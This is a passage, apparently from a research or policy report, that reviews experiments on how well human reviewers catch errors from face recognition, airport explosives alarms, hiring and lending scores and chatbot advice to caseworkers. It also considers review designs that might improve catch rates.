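Carragher and Hancock ran five online experiments with 608 participants in the UK. Each person first judged 84 pairs of faces unaided and then judged a second set of 84. Half the pairs in each set showed two different people. For the second set, some participants saw a real face-recognition network's answer beside each pair, while a control group continued unaided. The network made no mistakes on these pictures, so the researchers reversed some of its answers. In most of the experiments, they reversed the answers for the pairs closest to the network's threshold.

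| Machine's accuracy | What was particular to the group | People alone | People with the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.6% | Saw the answer only | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| 97.6% | Saw a similarity score as well | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| 92.9% | Knew the machine's accuracy | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| 92.9% | Did not know it | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| 90.5% | Machine erred on pairs that people find easy | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| 90.5% | Machine erred on pairs that people find hard | 76.5% | 83.1% |
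| 54.8% | Knew the machine's accuracy | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| 54.8% | Did not know it | 76.0% | 75.0% |

An accurate machine improved people's scores by roughly 7 to 10 points, but every group did worse than the machine would have done alone. Most of their mistakes came from overruling the machine when it was right. The machine with 97.6 per cent accuracy was wrong on two of 84 pairs, while the people who saw only its answers made about 14 mistakes each on average. At most two of those mistakes could have come from accepting a wrong answer, so they must have overruled about 12 right ones.

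They also missed errors that the machine did make. In that experiment, when the machine called pairs of different people "same", accuracy on those pairs fell about 15 points below what people achieved unaided. The control group's results suggest that the wrong answer caused about 12 of those points. A wrong answer from the machine reduced accuracy even on pairs that about nine in ten people or more judge correctly unaided.

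Participants' scores stayed about the same when they used a system that was right on barely half the pairs, even when nobody had told them how inaccurate it was. This suggests that they noticed. Reviewers may therefore be more easily misled by a system that is nearly always right, because they have little reason to suspect it.

The aided scores of 81 to 87 per cent mostly reflect pairs on which the machine was right, so they do not measure the share of false alerts that guards will catch. A reviewer who accepted every answer from the machine that was 97.6 per cent accurate would have scored 97.6 per cent without catching any of its errors.

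### When wrong matches are rare

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In experiments by Papesh and Goldinger (2014), summarised by Mueller and colleagues, participants missed 25 per cent of the face pairs that showed different people when such pairs made up half the test, and nearly 50 per cent when they made up a tenth. Researchers later found the effect in professional groups too.

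Impostors at a passport gate are far rarer than one in ten. At a shop door, the relevant rate is the share of alerts that are wrong, because the guard compares faces only after an alert. In Western Australia, only about one police alert in 32 was wrong, so officers had to spot errors rarer than those in the experiments. If a very loose threshold meant that only 4 per cent of alerts were right, reviewers who got used to rejecting nearly everything would probably reject some of the people the deployer wanted to find.

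A stricter threshold can therefore lower the share of false alerts that reviewers catch. It is usually still worthwhile, because the number of false alerts falls faster than the share caught. If the venue has nine false alerts a day and reviewers miss 25 per cent of them, it wrongly refuses about two people a day. If a stricter threshold cuts false alerts to one a day and reviewers miss half of them, the venue wrongly refuses one person every two days.

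Mueller and colleagues combined rare mismatches with the real output of an accurate system. In their study, 110 Londoners judged 160 pairs of male faces whose ethnic mix reflected the city's census, and 16 of the pairs showed two different people. Participants judged each pair unaided, then again after seeing the system's output. For 54 participants, the output was a similarity score between 0 and 1, with a threshold of 0.5. The other 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". The researchers told all participants that the system had been more than 99.9 per cent accurate on similar tests.

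Both groups improved by about the same amount, and no participant equalled the system's perfect accuracy. But participants who saw only the verdict were more inclined to answer "match" and made more mistakes on different-person pairs. Those who saw the score adjusted their answers less when the score was close to the threshold, where an error is most likely.

The bias toward "match" appeared within the first 40 pairs, even in the answers people gave before they saw the output for that pair. Reviewers who answer first may therefore still be partly influenced by what they have learned about the machine. In a further experiment, 111 people who saw no output had a bias similar to the verdict-only group's. The scores may thus have weakened a bias that rare mismatches produce even without any output.

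The system was right on every pair, so Mueller and colleagues could measure how people use correct answers but not how many wrong ones they would catch.

### Easy and hard errors

The chance of catching an error also depends on how hard the pair of faces is to judge. *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching* (Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo, 2025) describes an experiment in which 320 people in five European countries each judged 30 pairs from either a normal or a hard set. Most participants gave an answer, saw a suggestion from a simulated system and could then change their answer. The system's accuracy was 95, 50 or 5 per cent, or it rose or fell during the test. People given the hard set were less accurate, more easily misled by wrong suggestions and less aware of how good the system was.

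People can be much less accurate on hard pairs than on easy ones. Carragher and Hancock identified the four different-person pairs that people found hardest in each half of their test. Unaided participants were right on 53 per cent of these pairs in one half and 60 per cent in the other, compared with about 97 per cent for the easiest pairs.

A false alert is a pair that the software scored as similar, so many false alerts are likely to be hard for reviewers too. But the pairs that are hard for people differ from those that are hard for software. In Carragher and Hancock's data, the network's similarity scores correlated only weakly with human accuracy on different-person pairs (−0.27). Fysh and Bindemann cite reports of passport gates that accepted men as women, an error that an officer who looked up would usually notice. Reviewers are most useful against errors like that and least useful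 against false matches between lookalikes.

### Lists of candidates

Software that searches stored images, such as the Metropolitan Police's, may return several candidates. The reviewer then has to choose among faces that the software selected because they resemble the person in the picture.

White, Dunn and colleagues tested this task in 2015 using commercial software and a database of millions of images. For each picture, the software returned a list of the eight most similar faces. Carragher and Hancock report that participants picked the right face from only 45 per cent of the lists that contained it, and correctly rejected 45 per cent of the lists that did not. Students made errors on more than half of the lists, and so did passport officers who used such software in their daily work.

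Lists that don't contain the right face are the most dangerous for innocent people. If police search for a shoplifter whose picture is not in the database, every candidate is the wrong person. At the rate in this experiment, a reviewer would still pick one of them 55 per cent of the time.

Heyer and colleagues found in 2018 that both novices and professional reviewers made more errors as the list of candidate faces grew longer. A police force can prevent some wrong identifications by showing reviewers fewer faces, but a shorter list will sometimes leave out the right one.

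### Morphed passport photographs

A morphed photograph is a digital blend of two people's faces. One of them uses it to get a passport and the other travels on that passport, relying on the photograph to look enough like both of them to pass a check by a gate or an officer.

Careful comparison is a weak defence against a morphed photograph, because the traveller does resemble it. The officer has to notice signs of manipulation, such as a blurred hairline or a double edge around the eyes, and a skilled forger can remove them. The catch rates in the experiments above come from unmorphed photographs of two different people, so a border agency should not apply them to morphs. Until it has tested its own officers with morphs, it would be prudent to plan as if the comparison at the gate will catch none. An agency can do more at the application stage by taking the photograph itself instead of accepting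 one from the applicant.

### What changes at a real gate

In the experiments where people judged a pair of faces with a machine's verdict, the participants were students or paid volunteers who had only two still photographs to compare and no queue in front of them. Some of the differences at a real gate probably make errors easier to catch there. A guard sees the visitor from several angles, can ask him to take off his cap, and can look at a driving licence.

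Other differences make the guard's task harder. A shop's watchlist picture may be a blurred still from a ceiling camera, worse than most test photographs. Fysh and Bindemann cite research in which people missed more different-person pairs under time pressure and during long sessions. They also say that an officer may have to supervise up to seven passport gates at once.

The effect of real consequences is harder to predict. A guard whose mistake could humiliate an innocent customer may look more carefully than a volunteer paid a few pounds. But a guard whose manager complains about every missed thief has a reason to accept a weaker resemblance as a match. Motivation also cannot make up for a lack of skill, and Carragher and Hancock point out that many professionals have only average ability even when they have an incentive to do well.

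The machines in several experiments were also much less accurate than current ones. Fysh and Bindemann's labels were wrong for a fifth of the pairs in their first two experiments, and Howard and colleagues' verdicts were wrong for half. Fysh and Bindemann quote projections from the European border agency in which passport gates accept only 0.1 per cent of impostors. Reviewers who work with a system that good will see very few errors and have more reason to trust it, so they may well catch a smaller share of its errors.

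### A range for planning

A deployer can reasonably plan on one reviewer catching between half and three quarters of false matches when comparing two clear pictures with the machine's verdict in view. Howard and colleagues' volunteers rejected 75 per cent of the different-person pairs labelled "same", and Fysh and Bindemann's students rejected 48 per cent when they were checking the labels.

Where wrong alerts are rare, pictures are poor or reviewers are hurried, the deployer should treat catching half as the best case and check that its plan still works if reviewers catch only 30 per cent. Nobody measured that lower figure directly, but it is plausible. In the experiment that taught students to trust the labels, they caught only 40 per cent of the different-person pairs marked "unresolved", even though no wrong verdict was pushing them towards "same".

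For the venue with 20,000 visitors a day, the choice of figure makes a large difference:

| Share of false alerts caught | Wrongful refusals a day with 20 false alerts | With two false alerts | False alert rate that allows one wrongful refusal a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 5 | 0.5 | 1 in 150,000 visitors |
| 50% | 10 | 1 | 1 in 300,000 visitors |
| 30% | 14 | 1.4 | 1 in 420,000 visitors |

As before, the table counts every confirmed false alert as a wrongful refusal. A guard who first asks for the visitor's name and looks at the visitor's identity card should refuse fewer innocent people, provided he believes the card over the alert.

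The venue should set its first threshold using the 30 per cent row, even though the system will then miss more of the people on its list. If seeded errors later show that the venue's reviewers catch more, it can lower the threshold.

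## Estimating how reviewers respond to bag alarms and eligibility scores

The planning range for face matching, in which one reviewer catches 30 to 75 per cent of wrong matches, does not apply to bags or benefit claims. A baggage screener searches an image for an object that could be anywhere in it or absent. A caseworker applies rules to a file and may need outside documents to find out whether a score was right. The machines' error rates also differ, as a passport gate is almost always right and an explosives detector often raises false alerts.

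### Explosives alerts at the checkpoint

At many airports, software examines each X-ray image of cabin baggage and draws a red frame, called an alarm, around anything that might be explosive material. A screener judges from the image whether the alarm is correct, and also looks for guns, knives and bombs that the software has not marked. A second screener opens suspect bags or tests them for traces of explosives.

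*Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) reports that good machines that X-ray a bag from several angles flag 75 to 90 per cent of explosives and raise false alerts on 6 to 20 per cent of bags without explosives. Computed tomography scanners, which produce three-dimensional images, could soon bring the false alert rate below 5 per cent.

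Very few passengers carry bombs, so airports insert pictures of prohibited items into the images of real bags. Together with covert tests, these planted items raise prevalence to about 2 to 4 per cent. Suppose that 150 of 10,000 bags show a planted bomb and that the software treats planted items like real ones. If it flags 80 per cent of these bags and 10 per cent of the others, screeners see 120 true alerts and 985 false ones, so about 11 per cent of alerts are correct. For half the alerts to be correct, the false alert rate would have to fall from 10 per cent to about 1.2 per cent.

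### Why screeners discount true alerts

*Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020), an earlier experiment with the same lead researcher, tested how 122 airport screeners responded to alerts of varying quality in a simulated X-ray task. The researchers varied the software's accuracy, its sensitivity (d′, also used to measure face matching) and the share of its alerts that were right.

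The software added little where screeners did well without it, but highly sensitive software helped a great deal where they did worse. However, screeners' compliance (how often they acted on an alert) fell as the share of correct alerts fell. When the software raised false alerts on 20 per cent of harmless bags and only 30 per cent of its alerts were correct, screeners ignored about half of the correct ones.

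False alerts make screeners less responsive to later alerts, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Each false alert takes the screener's time and holds up the queue. The screener learns that a red frame is weak evidence of a bomb and starts to require some further sign before stopping the bag. As a result, the screener dismisses true alerts along with false ones unless something in the image distinguishes them.

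A screener who distrusts the software will often still stop a bomb, because a device with visible wires and a detonator is recognisable with or without the software's frame around it. If the screener would not have recognised the device unaided, the frame is the only warning. Discounting alarms therefore does the most damage on bags with threats that screeners would miss on their own, which are the bags the airport bought the software to catch.

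The loss from ignored alerts can outweigh the benefit of having a person check them. If the software marks 80 of 100 bombs and screeners ignore half of those alerts, 40 of the marked bombs go through. Even if the screeners find all 20 unmarked bombs by eye, they stop only 60. They would have stopped at least 80 by opening every marked bag.

When 30 per cent of alerts are right, a screener who dismisses an alert without looking is correct seven times in ten, and a supervisor who watches the length of the queue may well approve, so it would be unfair to call the screeners careless. But a missed bomb does far more harm than an unnecessary search, and screeners experience only the effects of the search.

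Hügli and colleagues recommend giving screeners clear instructions on how to respond to alerts when fewer than half of them are right. By the arithmetic above, this is the case at any checkpoint with a false alert rate anywhere near today's figures.

### A frame in the wrong place

The software checks only for explosives, but it sometimes draws a box around a harmless object in a bag that also contains a knife. Researchers call this a miscue. The alert is a false alarm for explosives, but the bag still needs a search because of the knife.

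Huegli and colleagues tested the effect of miscues on certified screeners at an international airport, during working hours, and analysed the results of 99 of them. Each screener had 15 seconds to judge each of 534 realistic colour images. Of these, 64 contained a bomb, 32 a gun and 32 a knife. The software marked 48 of the bombs and raised 32 wrong alerts, so 60 per cent of its alerts were right. The wrong alerts all fell on harmless bags for one group of screeners, and on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the image for a second group. A third group saw half of each kind.

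Screeners in every group found 90 to 93 per cent of the bombs. The software alone had marked 75 per cent, so they must have found most of the bombs it missed. They also followed correct alerts far more often than wrong ones. They did much better than participants in the 2020 experiment's worst condition, probably in part because a higher share of the alerts were correct.

Screeners whose software produced miscues missed more knives than the other screeners, by about 8 percentage points. At most half of the knife images in any group had a misplaced frame, so if the frames did no harm on the other images, knife detection must have fallen by at least 16 points on the images with misplaced frames. Detection of guns, which are larger and easier to recognise, fell less.

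Misplaced frames did not change how quickly screeners worked. Screeners' stated trust in the software was equally low in all three groups, at about 3 on a scale of 1 to 7, so low trust did not protect them. One possible explanation is that screeners feel finished with a bag once they have dealt with the frame, and stop looking. That would be an error of omission, which can happen even when a screener correctly rejects the alert.

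Conditions at a real checkpoint are probably worse than in the study. Almost a quarter of the test images contained a prohibited item, and Huegli and colleagues expect miscues to do more harm when such items are rarer. The screeners had also just practiced on 66 images, with feedback after each, and knew the software's error rates. But the study covered a single airport, and many of the differences were small.

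Huegli and colleagues conclude that airports should send every marked bag to a second search, while screeners go on inspecting all the images for guns, knives and unmarked bombs. Screeners would no longer decide what to do about alerts, but a person would still check each marked bag, and opening the bag gives that person better evidence than the image does. An alert alone would not lead to a refusal, and the search would delay most passengers by only a few minutes. The rule would mean about 500 extra searches for every 10,000 bags at a 5 per cent false alert rate and about 2,000 at a 20 per cent rate. The higher number explains why some countries still let screeners dismiss alerts on the screen.

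### Advice to hiring and lending professionals

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, an experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. No experiment of comparable size has tested how visa officers or benefit caseworkers respond to a discriminatory score, so this one, on hiring and lending, is the nearest substitute.

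The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and decided how much of a loan they would pay back. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of system to predict performance. The discriminatory kind used gender and nationality, and the fair kind left them out.

Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times, using short profiles that gave gender, age, nationality, education, income and an interview score. The professionals earned more if the person they picked did more sums or repaid more money. One group of 460 chose unaided, 474 saw the fair system's grades, and 477 saw the discriminatory system's grades. The researchers told both aided groups how the system they saw treated gender and nationality, and that they did not have to follow it.

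The professionals were as likely to follow a system they had been told might discriminate as one they knew to be fair. The discriminatory system introduced a bias against women and against Italians into their choices. The fair one reduced discrimination against men, but the professionals' own preferences still affected whom they chose.

Published accounts of the study differ on how much the advice influenced overseers. EU Policy Lab (2024), the unit that ran the study, wrote in an early summary that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". The full 2025 report does not support so strong a claim, because the advice pushed their choices towards men and Germans, which it could not have done if they had ignored it. The report does not show that they mostly followed the advice either, since two groups can follow advice equally often whether that rate is high or low. With only two applicants, someone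 who never looked at the grades would still agree with them about half the time. The fairest reading is that the advice changed some choices and that people overrode it when it conflicted with what they already wanted.

Gaudeul and colleagues also tested whether a fair system could make a biased person more effective at discriminating. For example, a manager might hire a woman only if she is at least two points better than the best man on a ten-point scale. If a woman who is one point better applies, a manager working alone and judging roughly will sometimes overestimate her lead and hire her. With exact, unbiased scores, the manager will see that her lead is one point and reject her every time. The researchers interpret their results as easing this worry, but the reasoning is sound enough that an office with a fair scoring model should still check its final decisions.

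Interviews with 13 participants suggest why the warning about discrimination had so little effect. The interviewees generally put their employer's interests ahead of challenging how things were done, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override. A benefit caseworker earns no commission on claimants, so the financial motive would be weaker, but the wish to do what the employer seems to want may be just as strong.

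### Advice that fits a stereotype

Gaudeul and colleagues cite experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc as evidence that officials give more weight to advice that confirms their prejudices, but the experiments support a narrower claim.

In Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's study, participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert, so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc reported no automation bias. The study compared two sources of advice, so it does not show that people resist bad advice. Its result agrees with the face-matching finding that a verdict sways people equally whether it comes from a computer or a person.

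A second experiment, with 904 people, varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert again made no significant difference.

Both of these experiments used ordinary citizens. When the researchers repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, they again found no special deference to the algorithm, but the selective adherence did not reappear. This third experiment took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more aware of discrimination. That is plausible, since Gaudeul and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Jussupow and colleagues in which only evaluators who were aware of gender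 stereotypes relied less on a gender-biased system. But civil servants also differ from citizens in their training, and perhaps in how carefully they answer questions about ethnicity so soon after a scandal. One experiment cannot separate these explanations.

Selective adherence has one clear positive result, among citizens, and one failure to replicate, among the people who matter most for eligibility decisions. A study by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, which Gaudeul and colleagues also cite, supports selective adherence, finding that police officers followed a system's advice when it matched their professional intuition. An experienced officer's intuition may be useful and is not the same as prejudice, but this pattern means that the system adds little when the officer is wrong.

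Selective reliance is hard to see in an office's overall figures. Suppose a caseworker accepts every high fraud score for claimants with foreign names but carefully questions half of the high scores for everyone else. The overall figures would include a respectable number of overrides but wouldn't show that the review worked for only some claimants.

### Language-model advice to caseworkers

Benefit offices and charities have begun to use chatbots built on large language models to answer questions about eligibility. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested the effect on 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles. The caseworkers help people apply for SNAP, the US food assistance programme, but do not decide claims. They also cover many other programmes.

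Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP rules, based largely on errors that government eligibility workers commonly make. A control group of 31 had no help, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers fixed the suggestions in advance so that the chatbot's accuracy varied between caseworkers, from 53 to 100 per cent.

Unaided caseworkers answered 49 per cent of the questions correctly. The average was 57 per cent with a chatbot that was right on 53 to 73 per cent of questions, 73 per cent with one that was right on 80 to 93 per cent, but only 76 per cent with one that was right on at least 96 per cent. Gosciak and colleagues call this levelling off the "AI underreliance plateau". Even caseworkers whose chatbot was always right answered only 65 per cent of the hard questions correctly.

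The same people also followed wrong suggestions. The researchers compared results on 35 questions that had appeared with a wrong suggestion for at least some caseworkers:

| Questions | Correct with no suggestion | With a right suggestion | With a wrong suggestion | Chatbot accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% | 36% |
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
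| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

The last column follows from the others. It gives the accuracy at which the gains from right suggestions equal the losses from wrong ones:

break-even accuracy = (no suggestion − wrong suggestion) ÷ (right suggestion − wrong suggestion)

Almost any chatbot helps caseworkers on hard questions, because on their own they do no better than guessing. On easy questions, a chatbot helps only if it is right more than 80% of the time. That threshold is imprecise because it is estimated from only four questions, but it makes sense that the threshold is higher for easy questions. When caseworkers already know the answer, advice can do little to improve their accuracy but could lower it a lot.

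Nava, a company that worked with the researchers, built a real chatbot for these caseworkers. It scored 85 per cent on the study's multiple-choice questions, and 76 per cent when the researchers asked it a sample of 89 of them in open-ended form. It may well do better on easy questions, but an office should measure its accuracy on those separately before offering staff suggestions about rules they apply every day.

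Caseworkers in this study over-relied on some suggestions and under-relied on others because they could not tell good ones from bad. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its true accuracy (correlation 0.04). They reported following it about 70 per cent of the time, and their agreement with it did not differ significantly between good and poor chatbots. People who follow a fixed share of advice will reject some good suggestions and accept some bad ones however much the provider improves the software. The suggestions also didn't save time, as the typical question took 37 seconds with a chatbot and 38 without.

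Gosciak and colleagues asked the caseworkers not to use search engines or other tools. In an office, caseworkers could look up the rule, which should help them catch errors if they have time and suspect a mistake. About 37 per cent of the participants failed a demanding attention test during the study. The researchers kept them in the main analysis, reasonably arguing that real caseworkers are busy and distracted too.

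### Working conditions in welfare offices

Experiments like these leave out most of the ways an office affects the people who work in it. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues that research on the oversight of automated decisions has focused on people's cognitive limits and neglected the circumstances in which they work. She used several methods to study how staff in Polish employment offices dealt with the system that sorted jobseekers into categories. She identifies four kinds of factors that shape their oversight: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

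Each could matter in a benefit office. Policy may leave a caseworker no room to soften the result, as in the Dutch childcare benefits affair. If the organisation counts completed cases, every override takes time away from completing others. A caseworker trained in social work may feel entitled to disagree with a score where a clerk would not. The technology determines whether the screen shows any reason for the score.

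A caseworker who accepts a doubtful score because there are only eight minutes for each file is not necessarily showing automation bias, and neither is the guard who has four seconds to judge a blurred picture. Training that caseworker to be more sceptical would not help. The office would have to allow more time for each file or change the consequences of overriding a score.

New software also tends to arrive with other changes. AUTO-WELF (2025), a research project on automation in welfare, reports that caseworkers must regularly adapt their work to new systems while their organisations' demands change, and that tasks and responsibilities often change too. An office that introduces a score and cuts its staff in the same month cannot tell which change affected its caseworkers' decisions. Field research of this kind cannot supply a catch rate, but it can explain why a rate measured in a quiet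 room might not hold in an office, and usually why the office rate would be lower.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and selective reliance

The same reviewer can show all three patterns, sometimes in one afternoon, and they call for different remedies.

| Pattern | Conditions that favour it | Evidence at a gate | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance: following wrong outputs, or not looking beyond them | The reviewer cannot easily check the output; a frame or suggestion draws attention away from other evidence | Airport screeners missed knives when a frame pointed elsewhere | Non-profit caseworkers followed wrong suggestions, even on easy questions |
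| Under-reliance: dismissing right outputs | Most alerts are false; each one costs time; the reviewer cannot tell how good the system is | Airport screeners ignored about half of the true alerts when 30 per cent were right | Non-profit caseworkers rejected right suggestions on hard questions |
| Selective reliance: following outputs that suit the reviewer | The decision leaves room for preference; the output fits a stereotype or the employer's interests | Police officers followed advice that matched their intuition; civil servants showed no ethnic pattern | Hiring and lending professionals overrode fair advice to suit their preferences; citizens followed advice that fitted a stereotype |

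Only the airport studies tested working gatekeepers on a task close to their own job, though the bags were simulated. An airport can therefore plan with some confidence that its screeners will ignore many true alerts if fewer than a third of all alerts are correct, and that a rule to search every flagged bag will prevent most of these misses.

A benefit office has to start with an estimate from another setting. When the caseworkers in Los Angeles were given a wrong suggestion, they still answered correctly 30 per cent of the time on easy questions and 13 per cent on hard ones. Government eligibility workers should do better because they specialise in fewer programmes. Still, until an office has measured its own staff, it would be prudent to assume that they will correct no more than three in ten wrong recommendations, and fewer where the rules are complicated.

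Studies disagree about whether officials show selective reliance at all, so there is no usable figure for it. An office can check its own caseworkers by comparing how often they override the same score for different groups of claimants.

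## Designing the review: what is shown, in what order, to how many people

A deployer whose reviewers miss a third or more of the machine's errors can redesign the review before looking for better reviewers. It can change when the reviewer sees the machine's answer, how the screen presents it, what the reviewer must do before moving on, and how many people review each case. Researchers have tested most of these changes, but rarely in gate decisions. Much of the evidence comes from volunteers who judged criminal cases, meals or hotel bookings.

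### A judgement before the machine's answer

People who see an answer first tend to start from it and adjust, which psychologists call anchoring. A deployer can try to prevent this by requiring the reviewer to record a judgement before seeing the machine's conclusion.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether people judge differently before and after seeing an AI's rating. In the study, 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A supposed AI system also rated each case, and its rating in the third case contradicted the statements. In that case, 66 per cent of the people who judged before seeing the AI's rating were right, compared with 37 per cent of those who judged after seeing it.

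Most of this advantage disappeared a step later. When the people who had judged first saw the wrong rating and could confirm or modify it, only 43 per cent gave the right answer, compared with 34 per cent of the other group at the same step. That difference could be due to chance. Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the wrong rating, but 67 chose "medium" instead.

A reviewer's first judgement therefore protects a visitor only if it affects the decision. A venue could close the alert when the reviewer answers "different people", and let the reviewer change that answer to "same" only when there is new evidence, such as another camera frame.

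Judging first also has a drawback when the AI rating is right. In the two cases where the rating agreed with the statements, 63 per cent of people who saw it first judged both correctly, compared with 35 per cent of those who judged without it. In a benefit office the main drawback is the extra time, because a caseworker who reads the whole file before seeing the score has already done the work the score was meant to save.

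Where the software checks everybody, it is easy to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's result. *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (2023) describes a simulated airport identity check in which participants compared the document photograph with a live picture and entered a judgement on the first page. The second page showed the machine's tick or cross and its confidence. Earlier work by the same team had found that this order increased accuracy.

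At a venue, however, a pair of faces reaches the guard's phone only if the software has matched them, so the alert itself reveals the software's answer. To get an independent judgement, the venue has to mix alerts with decoys, which are pairs the software did not match. It can make the decoys from pictures that the same cameras took of consenting staff, so that no extra visitors are scrutinised.

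In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested how well people catch face-recognition errors when they don't know the machine's answer. They showed 801 untrained volunteers a mix of true matches and false matches made by four commercial products. The volunteers accepted between 8.5 and 21 per cent of the false matches, depending on how strict the software's setting was. They did much better than the students in the earlier experiment, who accepted about half of the different-person pairs wrongly labelled "same".

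The pictures were high quality, though, and three quarters of the pairs showed different people, which may have made the volunteers more likely to answer "different". They recognised only 67 per cent of the true matches. Most finished their 12 pairs within ten minutes, so a decoy takes a reviewer about 50 seconds.

### A score band in place of a verdict

A score shows reviewers how borderline the system's decision was, which a green frame or the word "match" does not. In the earlier face-matching study, the Londoners who saw scores made fewer mistakes on different-person pairs than those who saw only a verdict. The EDPS also recommends that systems give reviewers a confidence score.

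Reviewers can mistake a raw score for the chance that a match is right. To prevent this, a venue could sort its alerts into two or three score bands and show how often past alerts in the same band proved correct, for example "6 of the last 20", which takes a second or two to read. This works only where staff know, for enough past alerts, whether the match was right. A supermarket with one alert every three days would need months to fill a single band.

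High scores are the more serious problem. In the study by Edakoth and colleagues, volunteers missed false matches with the highest scores more than twice as often as false matches with the lowest. A "strong" label would push reviewers towards answering "same" on the pairs they already judge worst. It is safer to show the score band after the reviewer's first judgement, and to treat a low band as a reason for doubt without treating a high one as confirmation.

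How many false matches reviewers miss also depends on the product. At the strictest setting, the volunteers missed nearly twice as many of one product's false matches as of another's, although the four products were about equally accurate. A deployer can't see this difference in an accuracy test of the software alone, so it should ask the provider for examples of the product's false matches and test its own staff on them.

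### Delays, answers on request and warnings

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people must stop and think before they accept an answer. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve this purpose, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three alternatives to showing people an AI system's suggestion immediately. Their analysis covered 199 people in an online experiment. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to find and replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient three times in four. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for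 it.

| When the suggestion was wrong | Found the right ingredient | Followed the suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown at once | 8% | 64% |
| Any of the three forcing designs | 27% | 48% |
| No suggestion at all | 49% | – |

The three forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but when the suggestion was wrong, people still did far worse than those who never saw it. Across all meals, including those where the suggestion was right, forcing made no difference to accuracy. The three designs did not differ significantly, so a deployer has little reason to choose the slowest. A 30-second wait on each of the venue's 29 daily alerts would take less than 15 minutes a day, but a visitor can disappear into the crowd in 30 seconds.

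People who enjoy demanding thought gained the most from forcing but liked it less than the ordinary screen. A deployer can't assume that its guards resemble that group. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* studies the same trait in systems that adapt their support to the person. Such systems may eventually spare reviewers effort that doesn't help them.

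Later results are less encouraging. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people talked to a chatbot that steered them towards poor choices, such as a more expensive hotel with lower ratings. They followed it 72 per cent of the time without help, 54 per cent when a warning appeared at the moment of steering, and 63 per cent when they also had to write a reply to the warning. The last figure did not differ reliably from either of the others. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect in either direction, but it does not support adding a compulsory text box. *Who Does What*, a review of the roles that language models play in decisions, cites work in which cognitive forcing made automation bias worse.

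The timing of a warning seems to matter more than its presence. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants sorted images by whether they had more dark or light cells. On images where the AI's advice was wrong, people warned in advance that it could err made mistakes 32 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for people who weren't warned and 4 per cent for people with no AI. A standing reminder on the alert screen would therefore probably stop few wrongful refusals.

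### Explanations a reviewer can check

An explanation can show a reviewer where the machine went wrong, but it can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*, found that explanations reduced over-reliance in some situations. They argue that people choose whether to engage with an explanation, so their failure to use one is not an unavoidable limit of human thinking. But Bansal and colleagues (2021) reported that explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was right.

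A study of 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, which the EDPS describes, suggests how the two findings fit together. When the machine's recommendation was wrong, an explanation that was easy to read but limited in content led to significantly worse choices. An explanation can be easy to read but hard to check. A caseworker can read "High risk because of undeclared income" in two seconds, but she has nothing to test. If she instead sees "Employer reported €900 for March, claimant declared €0", with links to both documents, she can find out within a minute that the employer's record belongs to someone else with the same name.

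Explanations that a guard can check are harder to produce for faces. Two clear pictures side by side are better evidence than a picture in which software has coloured the parts of the face that contributed most to the score. A guard who sees a highlighted nose still has to decide whether the two noses are alike, and the highlighting draws attention away from other features, such as the ears.

*Who Does What* cites research by Steyvers and colleagues in which explanations led users to overestimate how accurate a language model was. A benefit office that uses a chatbot should therefore have it display the text of the rule and the relevant facts in the file, without a paragraph arguing for the conclusion. The caseworker will need time to read this material, which will otherwise serve only as reassurance.

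### Letting the machine decline to answer

A system can also pass a case to a reviewer without a recommendation when the score falls in an uncertain range.

The face-matching experiment with coloured labels allows a rough estimate of when this pays. Among the students who were checking the labels, withholding a wrong "same" raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, and withholding a right one lowered it by 11. If w is the share of answers in the uncertain range that are wrong, and both kinds of mistake count equally, withholding helps when

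21 × w > 11 × (1 − w)

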